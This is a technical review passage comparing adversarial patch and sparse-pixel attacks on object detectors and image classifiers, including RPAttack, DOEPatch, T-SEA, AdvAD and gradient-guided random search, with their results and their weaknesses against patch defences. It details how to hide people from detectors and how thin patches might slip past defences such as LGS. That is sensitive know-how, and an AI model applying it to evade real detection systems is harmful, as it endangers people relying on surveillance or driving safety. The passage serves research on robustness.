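Two other teams used the attacked models to decide where the patch should go. Zhang, Wang and Ruan (2021), in *Fooling Object Detectors*, call their method HNM-PGD, short for half-neighbour masked projected gradient descent. It computes a saliency map, averaging over several noisy copies of the image to make the map more stable, and keeps the pixels above

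threshold = mean + φ × standard deviation

The resulting mask is usually too large and too fragmented for the contest rules. A second step adds a pixel if at least half of its neighbours are in the mask and drops it otherwise, which removes isolated pixels and fills small holes. If the mask still breaks a rule, the method raises φ by 0.1 and tries again. Once the mask meets the rules, repeated gradient steps set the colours.

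The patches tended to land on meaningful parts of objects, such as a horse's eye, but they were blocky. The half-neighbour rule favours blocks because it deletes pixels on lines one pixel wide, which have only two of their eight neighbours in the mask. HNM-PGD scored 2,414.87 and came seventeenth. After reading the leading entries, Zhang, Wang and Ruan concluded that lines affect the model more than blocks and use fewer pixels, and that location matters less. They suggest that a block changes only a small part of what a network's filters respond to, while a line crosses a wider area.

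In *Object Hider*, Zhao, Yan and Wei (2020) called the location of the patches crucial and developed two ways to choose it. They finished seventh in the contest. The first method adapts Grad-CAM to object detectors. It makes a heatmap for each box, puts the heatmaps on a common scale, weights each by the square root of the box's area so that small boxes don't dominate, and adds them together. The patches go where the total is highest.

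Their second method is a vote across models. It first attacks each model separately, allowing the whole image to change but penalizing the overall size of the change, so the changes concentrate where they have the most effect. The small squares with the largest changes are selected for each model, and the squares with the most support across models become the patch. Zhao and colleagues added a third model, EfficientDet, to the vote. They think this method did better because it finds sensitive places during an attack, whereas a heatmap of the clean image can become inaccurate as the attack proceeds.

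Neither method did especially well with solid squares. Scores rose when Zhao and colleagues thinned the squares into grids and kept the best of several versions for each image. These scores cover only the two known models, so the maximum is 4,000.

| Patch | Heatmap | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Solid squares | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| Best of several grids | 1,936 | 2,400 |
| Best of several grids and sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

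Switching from the heatmap method to the vote method added between 117 and 464 points, while changing the shape and size roughly doubled the score. Part of that doubling comes from having more versions to choose from. Even so, these results fit Zhang, Wang and Ruan's view better than Zhao and colleagues' claim about location. However, the heatmap and vote methods both already pick sensible places, and neither was compared with random placement.

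### Squares and grids with the same number of pixels

The contest entries differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of shape. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) made a better comparison in *Adversarial Semantic Contour for Object Detection*. They tried to hide 1,000 people in COCO photographs using several shapes of roughly equal area, optimising the colours of each. When the shapes covered 3.5% of the person's area, Faster R-CNN still detected 86.8% of the people with a square over them, but 24.6% with a grid like DPAttack's. YOLOv4 detected 23.8% and 5.1%. At 5% of the person's area, the YOLOv4 figures were almost equal (2.6% and 2.0%), so the grid's advantage on that detector depended on the area being small.

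*To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up, extended the test to nine object detectors, and the grid beat the square on all of them. Splitting the square into four smaller squares helped on six models but hurt on SSD, YOLOv3 and YOLOX. Putting pixels in several places is therefore not enough to explain the grid's success, and its long, thin lines seem to matter more.

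Location still has some effect. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues placed adversarial noise on different areas of 500 images and measured how much each area helped the attack. Areas outside the object helped least on every model, and areas along its outline helped slightly more than those inside. When they drew the patch along the outline instead of as a grid, with the same number of pixels, the share of people Faster R-CNN still detected fell from 28.3% to 9.7%. This suggests that a patch should be on or around the object, and that within that area a good shape can make up for an imprecise position.

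### The hidden object detectors

Bao's attack transferred poorly to unknown models. The entry, which used no technique to improve transfer, scored 1,610.03 on YOLOv4 and 1,174.21 on Faster R-CNN, but only 355.69 on the two hidden detectors combined. Since the second factor in the formula always lies between 1 and 2, the attack removed on average between 9% and 18% of the hidden models' boxes.

The winners published no such breakdown, but their results show that some of the effect transferred to other models. Their attack on YOLOv4 alone scored over 2,500. YOLOv4 could contribute at most 2,000 points, so more than 500 came from models the attack had not used. Most of those points may have come from one of these models, Faster R-CNN.

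Patches with more pixels still failed to hide most objects from detectors they weren't trained against. In their 2023 paper, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained patches against three object detectors together and tested them on 15 others, changing about 15% of the object's area. On average, the 15 detectors found the target in 94.5% of clean images. That fell to 90.7% with a square patch, and further with patches made of lines, to 79.9% for a grid and 72.2% for an outline.

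### No patch detector in the contest

The organisers ran the altered images through the object detectors without first screening them with a patch detector. The contest therefore rewarded changing few pixels but did not test whether this helps a patch evade a defence. The changes were easy to see, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in their images is obvious.

The ten-region limit may have made the patches easier to find. Scattered single pixels can stay just below the sharpness threshold of 0.1 that LGS applies to each block. A horizontal line one pixel wide creates sharp edges along two rows, or 30 of a block's 225 pixels, which brings the average to about 0.13. Hayes's defence might miss the line, because its erosion step could delete it if the saliency map marked only the line itself.

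Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did test their shapes against other kinds of defence in 2023. They retrained Faster R-CNN with a loss function that widens the gaps between class probabilities. The share of people it found rose from 28.3% to 45.1% under the grid and from 9.7% to 28.5% under the outline, but hardly changed under a square patch, going from 85.0% to 84.6%. The thin shapes were still the stronger attacks after the retraining. Blurring the image also gave some protection against the more dispersed patterns, even though the attack took the blurring into account.

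## RPAttack: keeping the important pixels and training on two models

Most of the contest entries fixed the shape of a patch first and then optimised its colours. RPAttack, which Huang and colleagues published the following year, keeps changing the shape while the attack runs. It adds pixels where the object detectors still respond and removes pixels that have had little effect. It also attacks YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN together and is designed to prevent either model from dominating the training.

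### Adding and removing pixels

RPAttack starts with a trial run in which any pixel inside the objects may change. It adds up the gradients from every step, because a single gradient would describe the image at only one moment. It then picks the five cells with the largest totals, on the assumption that a large total marks a place that matters to the attack, and draws a grid of thin lines in each, much like the grids in DPAttack.

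The real attack then changes only the pixels on these lines. As it runs, RPAttack adds patches where the current gradient is largest, just as the contest winners reselected their pixels at each restart.

Once the attack is stable, RPAttack begins pruning by restoring the original colour of every pixel that has changed by less than a third of the average. If the average change is 90 steps out of 255, for example, it restores a pixel that has changed by 20. The rule is based on the assumption that pixels with small changes contribute little to the attack. That is usually a fair guess, but a small change can still matter a lot if the model is very sensitive to that pixel.

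The timing of pruning matters because the attack continues after each removal. If removing a pixel makes an object detectable again, the remaining pixels can still change to hide it. Pruning at the very end leaves no chance for this adjustment. An attack usually stops soon after the last box disappears, when the model's confidence may be only just below the detection threshold, so removing even a few hundred pixels that each contribute very little could bring a box back.

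### Results on two known models

On the test images of VOC 2007, a standard collection of everyday photographs, RPAttack hid every object from both YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN while changing 0.45% of the pixels. A last round of pruning cut this to 0.32%, so nearly three in ten of the changed pixels had been unnecessary. On a 500-by-500 image, 0.32% is 800 pixels, roughly a 28-by-28 square.

Huang and colleagues also ran RPAttack on the contest photographs, under the limit of ten connected regions. That limit makes it harder to thin patches, because removing pixels from a grid tends to break it into pieces. The score, averaged over images and summed over the two models, has a maximum of 4. RPAttack scored 3.149 and DPAttack scored 2.999, which matches DPAttack's own published totals for the two models. Another contest entry, Object Hider, had already reported the equivalent of 3.071 on the same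 models, so RPAttack's lead over the best published figure was about half its lead over DPAttack.

All these figures come from the models the attack trained on, and RPAttack's results include no test on any other model.

### How much the balancing contributed

In an ablation, where researchers remove one part of a method at a time, pruning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. RPAttack's other idea, balancing the gradients of the two models, raised the score only from 3.670 to 3.671.

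That difference of 0.001 is tiny. Under the contest formula, an attack that removes every box from both models scores 4 − R/2500, where R is the number of changed pixels. For such an attack, a score of 3.670 means 825 changed pixels, and an extra 0.001 means two or three fewer per image. The ablation used only images of sheep, which may have been too easy a test. If both models already miss every sheep, balancing can improve only the pixel count. Harder images might have shown a larger benefit, but there is no evidence of one here.

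The weighting formula offers another possible explanation. Huang and colleagues meant it to stop the attack over-optimising against one model while the other still finds objects, so the weights should depend on how far the attack has got with each. But as printed, the formula seems to give a model a weight of 1 whenever any of its boxes have disappeared. Once each model has lost at least one box, both weights would be 1 and the method would simply add the two gradients, so the balancing could act only in the early steps.

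The formula may contain a misprint, and the code Huang and colleagues released may compute the weights differently. Either way, the measured effect of balancing is close to zero, so RPAttack's results are evidence for pruning but provide almost no evidence about balancing.

### Why two models pull a patch in different directions

Other work gives a better idea of when balancing helps. Attackers usually train against several models to improve transfer, since a pattern that fools several known models seems more likely to exploit something that unknown models share.

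But a change to a pixel that lowers one model's loss can raise the other's. Suppose that making a pixel one step brighter would lower the first model's loss by 5 and raise the second model's by 1. The sum of the two losses would fall by 4, so the attack would brighten the pixel. If the first model's gradients are larger almost everywhere, the patch ends up working against that model alone, even though the two losses have equal weights.

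In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) trained square patches to hide people from both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Five versions used fixed weights for the two detectors, and a sixth used weights that changed during training. The scores below are average precision for people in the 288 test images of the INRIA Person dataset, so a lower score means a stronger attack. YOLOv2 was not used in training.

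| Weight on YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 87.00% | 91.04% | 80.68% |
| 0.5 | 82.66% | 50.29% | 78.41% |
| 0.8 | 82.71% | 47.83% | 76.20% |
| 0.85 | 82.06% | 54.83% | 78.01% |
| 0.9 | 66.08% | 68.85% | 72.39% |
| 0.95 | 40.25% | 76.45% | 69.88% |
| Changed during training | 45.09% | 47.10% | 59.64% |

With equal weights, the patch hardly affected YOLOv3 and looked much like one trained on Faster R-CNN alone. The balance shifted toward YOLOv3 only when its weight was at least nine times that of Faster R-CNN. This is probably partly because the loss adds up the confidence of every candidate box above a threshold, and the two models produce very different numbers of candidates.

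Unlike any of the fixed weights, the changing weights worked well on both models. They also gave the best result on YOLOv2, which matters more for transfer. The advantage was much smaller when the two training models were similar. For patches trained on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, average precision on the unseen Faster R-CNN was 62.44% with averaged weights and 60.91% with changing ones.

### Weights that follow the harder model

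DOEPatch sets its weights through a contest between two steps. One step changes the patch to lower the total loss, and the other changes the weights to raise it:

minimise over p, maximise over w:  Σ wᵢLᵢ(p) − (γ/2) Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

Here p is the patch, K is the number of models, and Lᵢ measures how confidently model i still finds people. The weights wᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Raising the total shifts weight to the model the patch fools least, so the next change to the patch concentrates on that model. The second term pulls the weights back towards equal values. If γ were zero, only the hardest model to fool would count, while a very large γ would reduce the method to a plain average.

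For two models, the maximising weight for the first is ½ + (L₁ − L₂)/(2γ), limited to between 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues set γ to 0.1, so a loss gap of 0.1 would be enough to move all the weight to the harder model. The method takes only a limited step towards the maximising weights each time, because training oscillates if the weights swing too far.

The main test of transfer uses two models that were not used in training, YOLOv4 and a version of Faster R-CNN built on the ResNet-50 image network instead of VGG16. Compared with no patch, the patch trained on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 lowered average precision from 94.60% to 44.05% on YOLOv4 and from 90.53% to 71.98% on this Faster R-CNN.

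Most of that drop did not require training on two models. A patch that Tan and colleagues trained in the same way on YOLOv2 alone reached 49.49% and 73.83%. Adding Faster R-CNN to the pair as a third training model made transfer worse, at 70.85% and 74.95%. The resulting patch was less effective than the one trained only on YOLO models, even against the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN. A more varied set of training models can weaken a patch against unseen models, perhaps because a pattern that has to work against all the training models does less damage to each.

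Transfer was even weaker on printed T-shirts. At two to four metres, the patch trained on the two YOLO models succeeded in 30.62% of images against YOLOv4 and 15.62% against the unseen Faster R-CNN.

### Two 2026 methods for reweighting

In *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed weights cannot balance object detectors that have different weaknesses and respond to training at different speeds. They correct each model's weight both for its progress relative to the other models and for how its own loss is converging.

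Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, present AdvAD, which trains on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN but not on SSD, another object detector. At each step it lowers a model's weight in proportion to the gradient of the total loss with respect to that weight. If the total is the weighted sum of the models' losses, that gradient is the model's own loss. For example, if two models each have a weight of 0.5 and their losses are 0.8 and 0.2, a step size of 0.1 lowers the weights to 0.42 and 0.48. After rescaling to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.47 and 0.53, so the model that the patch already fools now has more weight.

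DOEPatch's rule would shift the emphasis the other way. Zhu and colleagues chose it to avoid focusing too much on models with large losses. This may keep the training stable, but it could also make the patch less effective against a resistant model.

In RPAttack's comparison of training ensembles, a patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD left mean average precision at 21.00% on SSD but 33.09% on YOLOv5. A patch trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD left the figure for YOLOv5 lower, at 28.15%, even though it wasn't trained on YOLOv5. Including a model in the ensemble can therefore produce a weaker attack on that model than leaving it out, at least when another model takes its place.

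On COCO, AdvAD lowered the score on the unseen SSD to 32.08%, compared with 37.47% for AdvPatch, a 2019 patch that Zhu and colleagues trained on YOLOv5 alone, and 56.89% for a plain grey square. Removing the changing weights raised the SSD score by only 0.10 points, to 32.18%, and the scores on the two training models by 0.29 and 0.39 points. Zhu and colleagues call this consistent degradation, but differences this small could easily come from the random start of training. They also criticise DOEPatch's weighting as poorly matched to how object detectors work, yet did not compare AdvAD with it.

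The results suggest that weighting helps when one model would otherwise dominate the others, as Faster R-CNN did in DOEPatch. Weights have little to correct when an unweighted attack already works on all the training models, as it apparently did for RPAttack and AdvAD.

### Making one model behave like several

*T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) avoids the weighting problem by training on a single model and varying it. It has the same first author as RPAttack, but its patches are solid squares placed on people.

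The idea comes from an analogy with ordinary model training. A model that sees too few images learns their peculiarities and does poorly on new ones. A patch trained on one object detector can learn that detector's peculiarities in the same way. For the patch, the object detector is part of the training data, so more detectors should help, and so should anything that limits how finely the patch can adapt to one of them. T-SEA uses three such measures:

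- **Varied images:** It slightly crops, rotates and recolours each photograph before adding the patch.
- **A varied model:** Many networks contain residual blocks, which add a correction to their input. T-SEA randomly leaves the correction alone or multiplies it by a number between 0 and 2, each half the time, so the patch faces a slightly different network at every step.
- **A damaged patch:** In 90% of cases, it covers part of the patch with a grey square whose sides are 40% as long as the patch's. The patch then cannot rely on any one area.

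T-SEA also changes how quickly the learning rate falls and trains with a smaller patch. The table gives the average score on the seven object detectors that were not used to train each patch. The test counts each detector's own detections on clean images as correct, so the score without a patch is 100.

| Trained on | AdvPatch | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36.46 | 9.16 |
| YOLOv3 | 57.19 | 40.28 |
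| YOLOv3-tiny | 61.83 | 47.93 |
| YOLOv4 | 36.17 | 14.18 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 55.90 | 42.35 |
| YOLOv5 | 48.25 | 19.59 |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.75 | 10.91 |
| SSD | 51.61 | 19.29 |

T-SEA transferred better whichever model it was trained on, but the choice of training model mattered at least as much as the method. AdvPatch trained on Faster R-CNN beat T-SEA trained on YOLOv3 by more than 13 points.

The three measures also account for less of the gain than the table suggests. On YOLOv2, the new learning rate and patch size alone lowered the score on unseen models from 36.46 to 16.59, and adding the three measures lowered it to 9.16. In a separate ablation on YOLOv5 that tested each measure on its own, damaging the patch helped most, lowering the score from 48.25 to 32.54, compared with 39.40 for varying the model and 42.42 for varying the images. That ablation's baseline is supposed to include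 the new learning rate and patch size, but its scores are identical to those reported for plain AdvPatch, so the ablation may overstate what the measures add.

Zhu and colleagues got a different result when they retrained both methods on YOLOv5 and tested them on COCO. The unseen SSD scored 40.06% under T-SEA and 37.47% under AdvPatch. Their test covers all object classes, not only people, and their patches may differ in other ways, but T-SEA's advantage evidently depends on the set-up.

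### Fewer pixels and weaker transfer

DOEPatch, AdvAD and T-SEA all use solid squares, so none of them shows what happens to transfer when an attack changes fewer pixels. Song and Jung (2026) studied this on image classifiers in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. They made attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on five other convolutional networks and five transformers. They aimed to change 10% of the pixels (the attack's density) and limited each change to 10 steps out of 255. The attacks are therefore sparse perturbations and not patches in the strict sense.

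Sparse attacks that follow the gradient for each image succeeded almost every time on ResNet-50, but the best of them had an average success rate of 20.27% on the five unseen convolutional networks and 6.93% on the transformers. The most important pixels for one classifier are evidently often the wrong ones to attack in another.

Attacks of another kind train a generator, a network that takes an image and decides which pixels to change and how. It learns from many images, so it has less scope to tailor the changes to one image and one model. Three generators, called GPG, TSAA and EGS-TSSA, averaged between 25.23% and 32.99% on the unseen convolutional networks. Their loss has two parts:

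loss = attack loss + λ × sparsity loss

A larger λ pushes the generator to change fewer pixels, but nobody knows in advance which λ will produce a density of 10%. Density Feedback Control therefore adjusts λ after each epoch (one pass through the training images), based on the relative error, (density − target)/target. With a target of 10%, a density of 20% gives an error of +1 and λ goes up, while a density of 5% gives an error of −0.5 and λ goes down. Part of each adjustment carries over to the next, so the density tends to fall below the target before returning to it.

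This raised the average success rate on unseen convolutional networks from 32.99% to 42.09% for GPG and from 25.23% to 40.83% for TSAA, and both attacks changed slightly fewer pixels. But on two of the five networks, Inception v3 and VGG16, both attacks did worse than before.

In GPG's training records, fewer pixels generally meant weaker transfer within a single run. When Song and Jung raised the fixed λ near the end of ordinary training, density fell from 15.4% to 12.0%, and average success on the ten unseen classifiers fell from 24.7% to 19.9%. With feedback, density first dropped to about 4%, where success was 17.1%, and then rose to 9.9%, where success was 27.1%. Across runs, the choice of pixels mattered more than their number, since ordinary training at a density of 15.3% reached only 23.2%.

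To test whether the choice of pixels matters, Song and Jung took the generator from ordinary training and added back the pixels it had stopped changing since the previous epoch. Success on unseen classifiers rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, while adding the same number of random pixels raised it by only about 1 to 2 points. So under a fixed λ, the generator was dropping pixels that other classifiers were sensitive to.

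RPAttack's pruning could have the same side effect. It selects pixels by how much the attack on YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN has changed them, and a pixel that is superfluous there may be important for attacking a third model. Its pixel density of 0.32% is also about a thirtieth of that in Song and Jung's test. The comparison is indirect because they studied classifiers and small changes, but it is a reason to doubt that RPAttack's success on its two training models would carry over to other models.

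EGS-TSSA also shows the risk of relying on one model to determine which regions are important. It allows changes only in regions that contain important features for ResNet-50. With a fixed λ, this restriction helped EGS-TSSA outperform TSAA, the method it extends. With feedback, however, TSAA reached 40.83% on the convolutional networks and EGS-TSSA only 29.54%. Song and Jung examined the generator's output before the restriction was applied and found that feedback had improved it only outside the permitted regions.

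Averaging pixel counts can also make an attack look better than it is. The generators meet the 10% target on average, but over 60% of the images from GPG and TSAA exceeded it. When Song and Jung counted those images as failures, GPG's success rate over all ten classifiers was 7.95% and TSAA's was 6.41%, both below the best gradient method's 13.60%. Feedback raised GPG's rate to 13.74% and TSAA's to 15.72%. RPAttack's 0.32% is also an average over a dataset, so a defender cannot use it to predict how many changed pixels to expect in a particular image.

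Song and Jung used one source model, one dataset and one target density, and their training records come from a single run of each setting. That is enough to show that pruning can remove pixels useful for transfer, but not how transfer changes with density in general.

### Tests against patch detectors

The papers on RPAttack, DOEPatch, T-SEA, AdvAD and Density Feedback Control contain no test against a patch detector. Zhu and colleagues list NAPGuard, which is the name of a patch detector, among the attacks in their results.

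Tan and colleagues tested a different kind of defence by retraining YOLOv3 on images that included their patches. Retraining on the patch made with YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 raised average precision under that patch from 26.17% to 87.84%. It gave only partial protection against the patch made with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, under which the retrained model reached 66.51%.

T-SEA is the only one of the five that a later comparison tested against patch detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports average precision for people under T-SEA's patches with nine defences in place, including 48.89% with SAC, 62.98% with Jedi and 67.3% with a version of LGS. The best result was 81.94% with NutNet, which trains a network to rebuild only clean images and flags the areas it rebuilds badly. The patches were not designed to evade any of the defences. They were also solid squares,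 the shape in SAC's training images, so SAC can do poorly even against patches that are not sparse.

RPAttack and DOEPatch were not among the 13 attacks in that comparison. RPAttack's thin grids would be the more informative of the two to test. Under the same assumptions as before, a one-pixel line across one of LGS's blocks gives an average sharpness of about 0.13, and removing every second pixel lowers it to about 0.10, right at the threshold. Pruning might therefore help the patch evade LGS, but nothing in RPAttack's method favors removing pixels in that pattern.

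To try to evade a patch detector as well, an attacker could treat it as one more model in the ensemble. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* does this by adding the defence's output to the loss in its adaptive attacks on NAPGuard and Adyolo, a version of YOLO that also learns to label patches. The patch must then hide both the object and itself, and these goals can conflict, just as the goals of fooling two object detectors can.

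## How well gradients tell which pixels matter

The contest winners changed the pixels with the largest gradients, and RPAttack restored the pixels that had changed least. Both rules rank pixels individually by estimated importance. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) tests such estimates on image classifiers by comparing the gradient's prediction for a pixel with the actual effect of changing it.

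### Choosing k pixels and their colours

The attacker may change at most k pixels, each to any colour. The margin is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so the attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, which form more than 10⁴¹ sets of 20, not counting the choice of colours. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes that finding the smallest set that fools the classifier is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Attackers therefore look for approximate solutions, usually with the gradient.

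But a gradient describes small changes, and these attacks make large ones. Suppose that brightening a pixel by v changes the margin by −2v + 4v². The slope at v = 0 is −2, so the gradient predicts that a change of 0.7 will lower the margin by 1.4. In fact the margin rises by 0.56. If λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the pixel changes, the prediction can be wrong by up to

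λ‖v‖² / 2

where ‖v‖ is the size of the change. In this example λ is 8 and the error is 1.96. For a change of 0.01, the error would be only 0.0004, which is why gradients work much better for attacks that alter every pixel slightly.

### Random search, gradient steps and the standard test

Sparse-RS uses no gradient and keeps a random change only if it helps the attack. It starts with k random pixels, sets each of their colour channels to its minimum or maximum at random, and then repeatedly tries replacing some of them with other random pixels, replacing fewer as the run goes on. With k at 50, about 0.1% of an ImageNet image, Croce and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to 1.8% on VGG-16 and 4.2% on ResNet-50. PGD₀, a white-box attack that takes gradient steps and then cuts the result down to k pixels, reduced it to only 13.0% and 18.8% on the same models.

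In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu give every pixel a continuous score, because a mask of ones and zeros has no useful gradient. At each step, the k pixels with the highest scores form the mask, and the gradient adjusts both the scores and the colours. If the mask stays the same for three steps, the attack draws new random scores. One version adjusts only the colours of pixels in the mask, while the other adjusts colours everywhere, so a pixel that enters the mask later may already have a useful colour.

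The standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. Zhong and Liu's results on CIFAR-10 show why the test needs more than one attack. With k at 20, Sparse-RS left one classifier with a robust accuracy of 10.5%, while the two versions of Sparse-PGD left 6.3% and 5.8%, and the three together left 4.9%. On a classifier trained to resist Sparse-PGD, the two versions of Sparse-PGD left 84.6% and 81.7%, but Sparse-RS left 61.8%, so testing with Sparse-PGD alone would have overstated that classifier's robust accuracy by about 20 points.

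Sparse-PGD can fail this badly because it accepts every step, even one that makes the attack worse. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simple model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and the attack needs at least ten of them among its 20. If the gradient carries no information about which pixels are helpful, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. Random single swaps, kept only when they help, succeed after about 300 tries. It takes about 20 tries to find the first helpful pixel, and the attack keeps each one it finds.

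### What the gradient predicts and what happens

The paper ran a search on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet classifiers, stopped it partway and tried every possible addition or removal of a single pixel. It compared the results with two predictions based on the gradient. The add score predicts the gain from adding a new pixel at its best colour. The drop score estimates how much a pixel already in the set contributes, by multiplying the change made to that pixel by the current gradient.

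Gradients were poor predictors of how much adding a pixel would change the margin. The correlation between the predicted gain and the true change was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist small changes, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on ImageNet. The top-ranked candidates could be especially bad. On a robust ImageNet ResNet-18, the gradient predicted that adding one of the top 0.1% of candidates, about 50 pixels, would lower the margin by 0.074 on average. Adding one raised it by 0.020, whereas adding a candidate from the bottom 90% raised it by only 0.003, so a random pixel would have been a better choice.

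The paper's explanation is that the pixels with the largest gradients also respond least linearly, like the pixel in the v² example. On a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, however, the ranking was useful even though the predicted changes in margin were not. The top candidates lowered the margin by 0.072, compared with the 0.461 predicted from the gradient.

Gradients predicted the effect of removing a pixel already in the set better than the effect of adding a new one. On the four robust ImageNet classifiers, the rank correlation between the drop score and the true effect of removing a pixel was 0.63 to 0.65. The corresponding correlation for the add score was 0.06 to 0.12. The paper does not establish why. One likely reason is that most of the 50,000 or so candidates for adding would have almost no effect, so small errors can scramble their order. The highest of so many noisy estimates also tends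 to be an overestimate. The pixels already in the set, by contrast, are few, and the search has kept them because they helped.

The drop score was unreliable on some models. On the two classifiers trained against Sparse-PGD, its correlation with the truth was about −0.15. Across the CIFAR-10 classifiers, its reliability was closely related to which attack was stronger, Sparse-PGD or Sparse-RS.

RPAttack's pruning also evaluates pixels already in the attack, which is the easier task, but it uses only the size of each pixel's change, not the gradient.

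### Gradient-guided random search

The measurements lead to five rules, which the paper combines in an attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS):

1. Keep a swap only if the true loss improves, whatever the gradient predicts.
2. Follow the ranking of new pixels loosely.
3. Follow the ranking of pixels to remove more closely.
4. Set a new pixel's colour from the sign of the gradient in each channel, and don't spend further steps on colours.
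5. Don't propose the same pixel twice until the search has accepted a swap, because the rankings stay the same until then.

The temperature, T, controls how closely GRS follows a ranking. GRS chooses a pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is how many standard deviations the pixel's score lies above the average. A pixel four standard deviations above the average is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average one when T is 4, and 55 times as likely when T is 1. GRS uses 4 for additions and 1 for removals. In the paper's tests on two robust ImageNet classifiers, using 1 for additions as well weakened the attack, and robust accuracy rose from 7.4% to 13.0% and from 7.8% to 11.0%.

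The fourth rule requires less of the gradient than ranking does. With three colour channels, a pixel has eight extreme colours, so a random guess picks the best one 12.5% of the time. The gradient's signs gave the best colour in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet.

The table shows robust accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the result from the better of the two versions.

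| Classifier | k | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 6.8% | 8.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with a limit on each value's change | 20 | 7.2% | 9.4% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with a limit on total change | 20 | 10.9% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 61.4% | 80.5% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
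| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary training | 20 | 20.0% | 23.9% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary training | 50 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet XCiT-S12, robust transformer | 50 | 40.3% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

In 17 of the 18 main tests, GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it. The exception is the third row. GRS also needs less than half the computation, but it can't replace Sparse-RS for an attacker without access to gradients.

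Most of GRS's strength comes from checking each swap. Accepting every candidate swap weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy by 9.1 to 29.2 points. On five CIFAR-10 tests of an earlier version, replacing the gradient's rankings with random choices weakened the attack by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, and replacing its colours with random ones weakened it by 0.9 to 2.5. Gradient estimates of pixel importance therefore speed up a search that already works, but are a weak basis for an attack that never checks its choices.

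The paper includes no test against a patch detector. Fifty changed pixels spread over an ImageNet photograph would probably get past LGS, but a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours might remove many of them.

### Two pixels that matter only together

Even a perfect ranking of single pixels can miss the best set. Suppose an image has four pixels and the attacker may change two. Let a, b, c and d be 1 for a changed pixel and 0 otherwise, with

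margin = 1 − 3 × max(0, a + b − 1) − 0.4c − 0.4d

Changing pixel a or b alone doesn't change the margin, while changing c or d alone lowers it by 0.4. Ranking pixels by their individual effects therefore selects c and d, which leaves the margin at 0.2, and the attack fails. Changing a and b together would lower the margin to −2.

A search that swaps one pixel at a time can still miss the pair, even if it tests the true loss. From c and d, every one-pixel swap raises the margin to 0.6, so the search rejects it. Swapping both pixels at once finds the pair. Sparse-RS and GRS could find such pairs early on, when they swap more pixels at once.

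Such cases may be uncommon. In the GRS measurements, the effect of swapping two pixels almost matched the sum of the separate effects of adding one and removing the other, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. So the gradient's errors there seem to come mainly from the size of each change rather than from interactions between pixels. However, the measurements did not include adding two pixels together, as this example does.

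### Choosing places for several small patches

An attacker who changes small patches instead of single pixels has to choose where to put each patch and what to put in it, and the best contents depend on the location. Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024) choose both together in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* by starting with an attack on the whole image and trimming it down to patches.

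Each trimming step keeps roughly half the pixels. To choose them, the method draws up to 1,000 random masks of the next size, runs the model with only the masked pixels changed, and scores each pixel by the average loss over the masks that contain it. For patches, every mask consists of whole patches. The method keeps the patch with the highest total score, sets the scores of its pixels to zero so that they aren't counted again in overlapping patches, and repeats. Between trims, it optimises the colours again while randomly leaving out pixels, so that the attack doesn't depend on pixels that may soon be removed.

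This averaging can detect pixels that work together. If all four pixels in the earlier example have already changed, the method would try the six possible pairs. The margin averages about −0.27 for pairs containing a, and the same for b, compared with 0.47 for c and d, so the method would keep a and b. Trimming gradually helps because when a mask keeps half the pixels, a mask that contains a also contains b about half the time. If the method cut 50,176 pixels to 224 in one step, only about 0.4% of the masks containing a would also contain b. Nemcovsky and colleagues nevertheless assume that the attack depends mainly on individually important pixels and not on "a well-correlated group".

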